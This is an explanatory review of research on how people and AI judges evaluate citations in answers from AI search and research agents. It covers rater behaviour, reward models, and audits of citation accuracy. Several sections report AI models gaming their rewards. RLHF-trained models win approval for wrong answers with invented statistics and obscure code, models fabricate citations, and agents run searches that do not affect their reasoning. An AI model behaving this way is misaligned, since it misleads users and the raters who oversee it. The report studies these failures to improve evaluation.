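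Checking only the doubtful claims is a sensible way to save time, but it misses plausible errors. Most people would expect injuries to fall after a town lowers its speed limit, so a rater would see little reason to open the county's report to check the 38% figure in the Harnwick answer.

### When links help people reject a wrong answer

The experiment with Theta found a more encouraging effect, because Kim and colleagues measured whether participants adopted wrong answers as well as how they felt about them. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts. Fewer than half of pilot participants answered each one correctly. Theta was right half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

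| What Theta provided | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with the bare wrong answers more often than the bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions on which most people's guesses are wrong.)

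Links without an explanation cut participants' agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised their agreement with right ones by six. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. When a wrong answer came with links and an explanation, as answers from browsing agents nearly always do, participants followed it 76.9% of the time, almost as often as when it had neither.

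The links also led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, even where Theta was wrong, so participants who opened them had a good chance of finding the correct answer. A browsing agent's links may not be as reliable. Kim and colleagues caution that broken or worthless links would presumably not help, and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Even when the sources were good, opening them did not guarantee a correct answer. When Theta was wrong and provided links, participants who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Those who opened a source and still answered incorrectly may have opened the wrong link of the three, failed to find the relevant passage, or read it and believed Theta anyway.

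Links also made participants more confident when they were following bad advice. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with links.

Participants could have spotted some errors without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with these self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

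The position of sources on the screen may matter too. He and Liu compared four displays:

- a list that stayed hidden until the participant opened it
- a card that appeared when the mouse was over a citation
- a list at the end of each reply
- a sidebar that kept each source level with the sentence citing it

The display had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the assistant, but it did affect the critical thinking scores that an AI system gave their essays. With few citations, the sidebar group scored worse than the group with the hidden list. The sidebar group improved relative to the others as the number of citations grew and, based on the study's rounded coefficients, overtook the hidden-list group at around 18 citations.

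This result is suggestive at best. The researchers tested many outcomes, and the number of citations depended partly on what participants asked the assistant, so people who saw more citations may have been more engaged to begin with. Still, research reports often have far more than 18 citations, and task designers could easily try showing raters the sources alongside the claims.

### What voters reward

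Trust scores and quiz answers don't directly show which of two answers people would prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this on a public website where people asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. The site collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and uses the difference in strength to predict who wins. They extended it to include features of the answers themselves. With one feature, the model is:

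$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta(x_A - x_B)]}}$$

Here θ is the strength of each system and x is a feature of its answer, such as the number of citations. β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The researchers put the differences between answers on a common scale to compare features.

The coefficient (β) for the number of citations was 0.209. If two systems are equally strong, a one-unit advantage on that scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, so a one-unit advantage in length would raise the chance to about 58%.

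Voters also favored some kinds of source over others, after the researchers accounted for the number of citations. Answers did better if they cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) or social media (0.057), and worse if they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The Wikipedia result may reflect articles that suited the question poorly rather than distrust of the site. In the losing answers that the researchers read, the articles were often too broad for the question, or the question was about recent news. One voter who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more current information.

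The most worrying result is that voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI system to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

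Less damning explanations could account for part of this. An answer with many citations usually makes many claims, and voters may have liked the extra detail. Many of the "irrelevant" pages were close to the subject or nearly supported the answer's claim, so voters would have had to read carefully to notice the problem. And when Li and Aral kept the text the same and changed only the links, the effect on trust was small. The votes probably reflect a preference both for citations themselves and for the kind of answer that has many of them.

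A reward model trained on these votes will give higher scores to answers with more citations, whatever the voters' reasons were. If irrelevant citations raise the score nearly as much as supporting ones, training an agent with that reward model will do little to teach it to find pages that support its claims.

### From these participants to paid raters

Paid raters probably check sources more than people searching Google do, because they have instructions and their job is to judge the answer. A rater whose form requires a verdict on each citation is likely to open more than 1% of them.

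Other differences put raters at a disadvantage. The voters Miroyan and colleagues studied judged answers to their own questions, so they knew what they wanted to find out and might have had a use for the answer. A rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question and has no use for it.

Participants in the Theta experiment resemble raters more closely, because they were doing paid work on questions with correct answers. Everyone received $3.75, however many sources they opened. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when links were available but they opened none. If the extra minute was spent checking, someone who checked all four answers with links would add about four minutes to a typical 15-minute session and earn about a fifth less per hour. A rater who gets a fixed fee per answer has the same reason to skip the links,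 unless the project pays for the time or inspects the work.

Attention may also fade over a long session, although the evidence is mixed. Li and Aral found that people with links spent more time than other groups on the first three answers, but the difference then shrank. Ding and colleagues found no decline in how often people checked citations over ten questions. A typical participant finished in less than 20 minutes in both studies, so neither provides much evidence about people who rate answers all day.

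These four experiments all recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, so they don't show what trained raters do. Some rating projects, including WebGPT, publish how long their raters take, but an average time doesn't show whether raters spent it reading sources or rereading the answer. To find out, a project has to record which links each rater opens and for how long.

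High stakes do not ensure that somebody checks the sources either. Western Australia's government learned of the false references in its Deloitte study from a Reddit post. Anyone could have spotted them by trying to look them up, even without expertise in university mergers.

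## How a wrong answer with convincing sources wins approval

A false approval happens when a rater accepts a wrong claim or answer as correct. One false approval may do little harm, but the harm grows when a developer uses ratings to pick answers or train an agent, because both methods favor whatever scores well, including errors that raters miss.

### Why picking the best answer can make errors more common

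Nakano and colleagues found that when WebGPT's reward model picked the best of 64 candidate answers, raters preferred that answer to a single one from the model that wrote the candidates 68% of the time.

Higher ratings need not mean fewer errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers to some question are right, 20% are clumsily wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. A clumsily wrong answer might contradict itself or cite a page about a different town. A convincingly wrong one reads well and cites real, relevant pages. Suppose also that the rater always scores convincingly wrong answers highest, right answers next and clumsily wrong answers lowest. If a developer draws n answers independently and keeps the top scorer, that answer is wrong when at least one of the n is convincingly wrong, or when all of them are clumsily wrong:

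$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - 0.9^n + 0.2^n$$

| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers helps because it removes most of the obvious errors. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen answer is increasingly likely to be one of the rare errors that look convincing. The average score of the chosen answers keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

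The result depends on the assumption that convincing errors outscore right answers. If right answers always scored higher, the best of 16 would be wrong less than once in a hundred million times. If the rater couldn't tell the two apart and chose at random, about one chosen answer in eight would be wrong, however many the developer drew. So selection makes errors more common only if the wrong answers look better to the rater than the right ones, not merely if the rater is sometimes fooled.

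A wrong answer can easily win approval over an accurate one, because the accurate answer has to include the awkward parts of the evidence. An accurate answer about Harnwick would report an 18% fall in injuries and explain that studies of other towns disagree. A wrong answer that reports a 38% fall and cites one favorable study is simpler and more impressive.

Checking helps, but less than one might expect. If the rater in the example caught half of the convincing errors and ranked them last, the top-scoring answer of 16 would still be wrong 56% of the time. If the rater caught nine in ten, it would be wrong 15% of the time. Only the second rate is better than that of a single answer taken without selection.

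### WebGPT's warning about its own method

Nakano and colleagues warned that their method encourages a model to "cherry-pick references" that raters will probably find convincing, whether or not these represent the evidence fairly. Like the convincing errors in the example, such references would not disappear with more training, because the ratings reward them.

WebGPT's developers reported an early sign of this problem when they found that the model usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. They took 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions and wrote three questions about each, one skeptical, one neutral and one that took the false belief for granted. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the loaded one was why the government faked it.

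Loaded questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the researchers called this evidence suggestive because they had only 60 questions. More reassuringly, the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. Larger models were more likely to reject them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on whether models did so.

WebGPT's habit of accepting false assumptions in questions is only a weak sign of cherry-picking, because the model may have inherited it from GPT-3 rather than learned it from ratings. Either way, an agent that accepts a false assumption can search for pages that repeat it and cite them accurately, and a rater who checks only whether the pages support the answer would approve it. Nakano and colleagues hoped that debate, with models looking for evidence on both sides, would reduce the problem.

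### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests how training a model on approval affects raters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model to score well on a reward model.

The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters from the freelancing site Upwork saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

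Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, to imitate raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

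| Task | Raters' accuracy, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgments | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one version of the reading task, raters were less accurate than chance after the models were trained. Raters had a reason to try, since they were paid $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after training.

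Training removed most of the model's clumsy errors. Before training, one argument for a wrong answer started by defending choice A and finished by defending choice B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the model backed them with invented statistics or fragments picked from the passage. One rater approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model's wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

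### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that mistakes in the training setup produced much of this result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In the full critique on ICLR Blogposts, they report that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The reward model received no passage. So the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers.

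The critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models, and used a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned to do little better than guessing, so access to the text made a large difference.

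They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human ratings. For programming, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long articles.

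The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training. A developer who wanted accurate answers would not hide the passage from both models, and the original paper should have disclosed that its setup did so. But the flawed setup is informative about rating cited answers, because a reward model without the passage is like a rater who never opens the source. Training on this reward produced arguments that fooled people who had the passage, though they had only three minutes with it. The rerun offers some hope that a model will learn to answer correctly if it has the evidence and its rewards depend on that evidence. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' own additional results, models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

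### References as a sign of quality

Raters can also approve an answer because of references that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave more credit to chatbot answers with several references but had no consistent way of judging those references. Some gave positive scores to Gemini answers whose references the researchers considered mediocre. The evaluators also liked dense answers, so it is hard to know how much the references contributed to their approval.

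However, more citations do not always help an answer win. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who could consult the cited papers. After accounting for length and content, a one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The same advantage in diversity, meaning that citations were spread more evenly over more sources, raised it by 1.8 points. The result for the number of citations is the opposite of Search Arena's. The difference may be due to the researchers' expertise, or to both answers in each pair drawing on the same set of papers.

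Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. Diversity affected these judges more, raising an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Developers often use AI judges in place of human raters, so an agent could gain from citing varied references even if no human or AI had read them.

Other researchers test AI judges by adding references to the answers being judged. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) follows a method from Chen and colleagues and adds book citations, website references or quotations from famous people. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an AI system adds fake studies and academic jargon to the wrong answer, then rewrites the right answer to sound casual and unsure. This test closely matches the assumption in the best-of-16 example, but because it changes both answers, a judge that fails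 might be reacting to the fake studies, the jargon or the hesitant tone.

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real, fabricated or no citations, in more than 220,000 prompts. Both real and fabricated citations increased errors. The largest increase, of 3 to 22 percentage points, came when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Because those claims were true, the study is better evidence that citations disrupt AI judgments than that they make false claims believable. The prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference.

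### Whether training teaches models to invent references

If raters reward references without checking them, training on ratings might teach models to invent references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for this in 12 versions of open models. Some were base models, and others were post-trained, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow instructions and give better answers. Each answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine, and a third of the questions had no correct citation.

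When the prompt required at least two citations, the share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74%. For base models it fell from 9% to below 1%, partly because they rarely cited anything. The size of the increase is uncertain, since a second way of scoring the same answers put it at 32% to 57%. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

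These results fit the theory that ratings reward invented references, but they don't establish it. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works, which a model is unlikely to recall, but this didn't happen. The models may instead have invented citations because they were instructed to supply them and had none. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". A proper test would have to change the reward during training.

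A browsing agent has less need to invent a reference because it can always find a real page. If nobody reads the page, citing one that doesn't support the claim works just as well.

### Training agents on citation rewards

Some developers now reward an agent directly for its citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives a detailed formula for one open research agent. Software extracts the claims from a report and gathers the text snippets that each one cites. An AI judge then scores each claim c:

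$$r(c) = \begin{cases} 1,\ 0.5 \text{ or } 0 & \text{if } c \text{ has citations} \\ 1 - \text{NeedCite}(c) & \text{if } c \text{ has none} \end{cases}$$

A cited claim gets 1 if the snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. NeedCite is 1 if an uncited claim needs a citation and 0 otherwise. The reward also includes a score for how relevant the citations are and a smaller check that each one matches a snippet the agent retrieved.

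This is much better than counting citations, but the formula has no term for whether a source is trustworthy or whether the agent left out contrary evidence. The five sentences of the Harnwick answer would score 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.6. If the agent added five easy claims with correct citations, such as the town's population and the names of the streets, the average would rise to 0.8 even though the answer still contained the two bad claims.

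Agents do learn to satisfy such rewards. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a reward based 20% on citation quality and 50% on a list of criteria for the report's content. They measured citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their sources. On a set of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised precision from 83.9% to 91.5% and recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. OpenAI's deep research agent had 77.4% precision and 43.1% recall on the same questions.

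With these gains in support, a rater who followed the links would find fewer mismatches between claims and sources. But the gains don't show that the agent chose more reliable sources or described the evidence more fairly, because neither measure assesses either.

Rewards for content can miss errors too. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible falsehoods, and scored both versions. The false version scored at least as well as the original in 6% of pairs under the researchers' own criteria, and in 13% under criteria that an AI system wrote after searching the web on the question. Nobody had designed these falsehoods to escape the scoring. But an agent in training tries many answers and repeats the ones that score well, so it could find more of the errors that the scoring misses.

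*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure called tool-call hacking. The paper argues that an agent rewarded only for correct formatting and a correct final answer can learn to run searches whose results don't affect its reasoning. Part of the evidence is that one such agent relied on fewer and fewer of its search tools during training, but this is only suggestive, since an agent might settle on one tool because it works best.

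One proposed remedy includes a reward for citing the passages that the agent marked as useful. By itself, this reward checks only that the passages exist and the markings are consistent. The remedy therefore adds a test that alters the cited evidence and rewards the agent if its judgment of the evidence changes accordingly. An agent whose citations don't affect its judgment should fail this test, but one that faithfully follows a bad source would pass.

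*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids judging whether a source supports a claim. Its agent reads a passage from a published paper with a citation missing and searches for candidates. It is rewarded only for finding the paper that the original author cited, so a persuasive but wrong choice earns nothing. However, another paper might support the passage equally well, and the original author may have chosen a poor source.

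### What a rater can look for

A rater who can't check everything should start where a convincing error is likely to do the most damage. Some features of an answer are good reasons to open a source or run a search:

- An exact figure comes with a vague source, such as "studies show" or an organization's home page.
- Claims that nobody would dispute have several citations, and the claim that decides the question has none.
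- The answer accepts a doubtful assumption in the question without citing anything for it.
- The sources all favor one side, or a single study carries a disputed conclusion.
- A short quotation from a long document does most of the work.

None of these features makes a claim wrong, and accurate answers often have one or two of them, so a rater should not mark an answer down for the feature alone. If enough raters did, training would teach agents to avoid vague sources and missing citations without necessarily making their claims more accurate.

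The list would direct a rater to the Harnwick answer's uncited claim about medical savings and to the single study of 12 towns. It would not lead the rater to check the 38% fall in injuries, because that is an exact figure cited to an official report. The rater can catch that error only by opening the report and finding the number.

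## Checking a claim against the page it cites

A rater who opens the county's report on Harnwick still has to find the right figure, compare it with the sentence and choose a label. Any of these steps can go wrong, as can the steps before opening the page.

### The check, step by step

The full check has seven steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Decide which claims need a citation.
3. Match each claim to its citations.
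4. Open the cited page.
5. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
6. Compare the claim with the passage, including figures, dates, scope and qualifiers.
7. Record whether the page gives full support, partial support or none, or contradicts the claim.

Step 2 needs a rule because people disagree about what is obvious. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, expected a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". They exempted only sentences such as questions to the user and a chatbot's remarks about itself. WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a source. The stricter rule is easier to apply consistently, but raters who follow it mark answers down for harmless uncited sentences.

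Projects also differ on which sentences a citation covers. Liu and colleagues counted only citations inside the sentence itself. Onweller and colleagues let a later citation cover a sentence, while Han and colleagues let an earlier one cover it. The same answer can get three different scores under these rules, so everyone on a project should use the same rule.

A page can contain the exact words an answer quotes and still not support the claim, because the text around those words can change their meaning. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes an answer about India's constitution that quoted, word for word, a web page's statement that the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The page was an exam question that listed this among several statements and asked which were correct.

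For step 6, *CompareDR* has useful instructions, although they were written for an AI checker. The checker must preserve a claim's conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications. A result obtained under different conditions does not contradict the claim. Several pages can support a claim together, but the checker must not fill in a missing premise.

The second sentence of the Harnwick answer is "Over the next three years, injuries on those streets fell by 38%." It needs a source, and its citation leads to the county's collision report. The rater looks there for injuries on the streets with the new limit. Suppose a table gives 250 for the three years before April 2021 and 205 for the three years after. The streets, the period and the type of event all match the sentence, but the size of the fall does not:

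$$\frac{250 - 205}{250} = 18\%$$

The page therefore contradicts the claim.

It is safer to look for the quantity the claim describes and then read its value than to search the report for "38", as a rater in a hurry might. If the search found nothing, the rater would probably record "no support" and miss the correct figure in the report. If it found a 38% fall in a row about cyclists, the rater might approve the sentence.

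Liu and colleagues would have called this partial support, because the report shows that injuries fell and they use the "partial" label even when the cited page contradicts another part of the sentence.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues turned such verdicts into two measures, citation recall and citation precision, which most later audits have adopted in some form:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{fully supported claims}}{\text{claims needing a citation}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{supporting citations}}{\text{all citations}}$$

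A citation that supports only part of a claim counts toward precision if the claim's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Here is an invented answer with ten claims and 12 citations:

| Claims | Citations | Claims fully supported | Citations that count as supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, each with one page that fully supports it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One claim with two pages, either of which would be enough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
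| One claim with two pages that each support a different half | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One claim with two irrelevant pages | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One claim with one page that supports half of it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One claim with no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: ten claims** | **12** | **7** | **9** |

Recall is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

Precision or recall alone can make an answer look better than it is. An answer with one good citation and nine uncited claims has perfect precision but only 10% recall. An answer that attaches every page it found to every sentence may have high recall, but it will have very low precision, and readers will struggle to find the relevant page. Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures into their harmonic mean, F1, which is about 72% in the earlier example.

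The Harnwick answer has 60% recall (three of five sentences) and 75% precision (three of four citations).

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 trained annotators audit four AI search engines on 1,450 questions each. Judging an answer with citations took about four minutes. When three annotators judged each of 250 sampled answers, pairs of them agreed at least 82% of the time. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

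| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Engines with more precise citations tended to seem less useful (the correlation was −0.96), with the most precise engine seeming the least useful and the least precise seeming the most useful. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from four systems whose usefulness scores differ by less than a third of a point.

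Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. An engine that copies sentences from a page will cite them accurately, even when those sentences don't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. An engine that strays from its sources can write something that fits the question better.

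YouChat got the highest usefulness score even though its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine. This shows that a first impression of usefulness can't replace checking the citations. It doesn't show that people like bad citations, because the annotators rated usefulness before they checked any.

### Why a working link is weak evidence

Citations from newer models usually pass a quick inspection. When Onweller and colleagues tested leading models, most of the links worked and led to relevant pages, but the cited pages did not support many of the claims.

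These results make it possible to estimate what a rater learns from seeing that a page is on topic. A page that supports a claim is almost certainly relevant to it, so the chance that a relevant page supports the claim is roughly the overall support rate divided by the relevance rate. For GPT-5.4, 47.7% of claims passed the check and 93.7% of pages were relevant:

$$P(\text{supports} \mid \text{relevant}) \approx \frac{0.477}{0.937} \approx 0.51$$

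Before opening the link, the rater should put the chance that the page supports the claim at 48%. Finding that the page is on the right subject should raise that to only 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on this test, it raises the chance from 77% to 80%. An irrelevant page is much more informative, because it means that the citation fails.

The increase is small because search engines choose pages for their relevance. An agent that searches for "Harnwick speed limit injuries" will get pages about speed limits and injuries in Harnwick, whatever it then writes about them.

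Some systems also choose citations after writing the answer, by looking for text that resembles each sentence. Worledge and colleagues examined 28 wrong citations from Google's Gemini, which worked this way at least some of the time, and found that 75% shared keywords with the sentence without supporting it. A similar system, built from GPT-4 and a Google citation tool, explained why people use plain English and cited a style guide for international technical standards. The guide does recommend clear language, but it isn't about plain English. (Whether an agent used the page it cites at all is a separate question, which takes its browsing record to answer.)

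A real scientific paper can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, audited 4,649 citations from three models, all to papers or records that exist. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong source. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%. By either figure, the most common problem was partial support, which a rater can't detect from the source's title.

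### Whether longer searches make citations worse

GPT-5.4's citations got worse when Onweller and colleagues let it search for longer. They ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentage of claims that passed the check at each limit on tool calls, such as searches and page visits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
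| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed high for both models. The paper attributes the decline to information overload, with the models increasingly mixing up what those pages said.

The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, but the percentages suggest that the samples were small. At 100 calls, GPT-5.4's three scores match 42 working links, 41 relevant pages and 16 supported claims out of 43. At two calls, its 78.6% matches 11 out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% matches 4 out of 5. Larger samples could round to the same figures, but all three of GPT-5.4's scores at 100 calls are unlikely to fit 43 by chance. If the samples were this small, one bad report could have moved a score by many points.

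The scoring may exaggerate the decline too. The judge compared each claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined two sources could fail against both. Agents that read more pages probably write more of these sentences. They may also write longer passages with a single citation at the end, leaving that one page to support more sentences.

Still, the decline is fairly steady in both models, and separate evidence supports the proposed cause. Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q to the component that introduced them. They attributed 84.7% of the errors to the lead agent, which assembles the final report from the other agents' notes. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were statements its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that had no source.

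The researchers then told the lead agent not to use uncited information and gave it the original snippets instead of summarized notes. Citation recall rose by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points, with no loss of quality in the reports. This fits the idea that citation errors arise when an agent merges and rewrites material, although the researchers did not vary the length of the search.

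The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but raters have no reason to treat a long search or a long list of sources as a sign that the citations are accurate.

### Why audits disagree

Published estimates of citation accuracy vary enormously, partly because the audits measure different things.

| Audit | What it checked | What it compared each item with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports from the leading commercial models | Each cited page separately | 39% to 77% supported |
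| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations from three models | The cited source | 37% fully supported, 47% partly |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in Google's AI summaries | All the pages cited anywhere in the summary | 89% supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements in Google's health summaries | The pages cited for that statement | 47% supported, or 57% after a correction |

The first of these comes from staff at the consulting firm PwC, and its figures need some caution. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their AI judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. For the relevance check, they gave the judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, less than a thousand words. They don't say whether the same limit applied when the judge checked facts. If it did, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence came further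 down the page, because it failed any claim it was uncertain about.

The number of questions is also unclear. The paper describes 130, but its results table gives the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report, and those shares include 83.3% and 16.7%, neither of which is possible with 130 questions. All 14 shares fit 30 questions per model, so the comparison may rest on far fewer reports than 130 questions would suggest.

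Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found a much lower error rate. They collected Google's AI summaries for trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and used an AI system to split them into claims and check each one. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims. For 7% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the pages conflicted with one another. In one contradicted claim, the summary said Artemis II orbits the Moon, while the source said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

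Two problems may have made Google's summaries look less accurate than they were. The researchers couldn't retrieve social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the error rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so the checker rejected forecasts that may have been accurate when Google showed them.

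Other choices made Google look better. A claim passed if any page cited in the summary supported it, even if that page was not attached to the sentence. The 11.0% also excludes claims that a page supported only in broader or less specific terms, which made up another 4.4%. The AI system missed about one in six of the facts in a sample of summaries, so nobody checked those. The verdicts it did give were fairly reliable, since people agreed with 98 of the 100 they reviewed.

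Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied the same Google feature in September 2026 and got a very different result. They used 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations. An automated classifier found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of cited statements. In one failure, the summary included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but that advice was on none of the cited pages.

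The classifier was too strict. People who reviewed 100 of its verdicts disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they thought the page did support the statement. After correcting for such errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated the true share at 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

Even the corrected figure covers only statements that had a citation. Another 4,996 factual statements had none. Counting those as failures and excluding statements the researchers couldn't check lowers citation recall to about 40%.

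Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of claims in summaries for health searches were supported, but they checked only 74 summaries. Agnoli and colleagues think their own questions were harder and the two checkers differed. The questions do seem to matter, because an earlier evaluation featured in The New York Times, which used the same classifier on non-medical questions, found 67% support. Comparing a claim with every page in the summary probably explains some of the remaining gap.

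Estimates for research agents vary too. Rao and colleagues cite results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench and still got much lower scores, so the choice of questions can't fully explain the difference.

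How audits treat partial support could alone explain a gap this large. In *OpenBioRQ*, 37% of citations pass if the source must support the whole claim, and 84% pass if it only has to support part of it. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used. Comparing models within one audit is safer than comparing results across audits, because every model is judged by the same rule.

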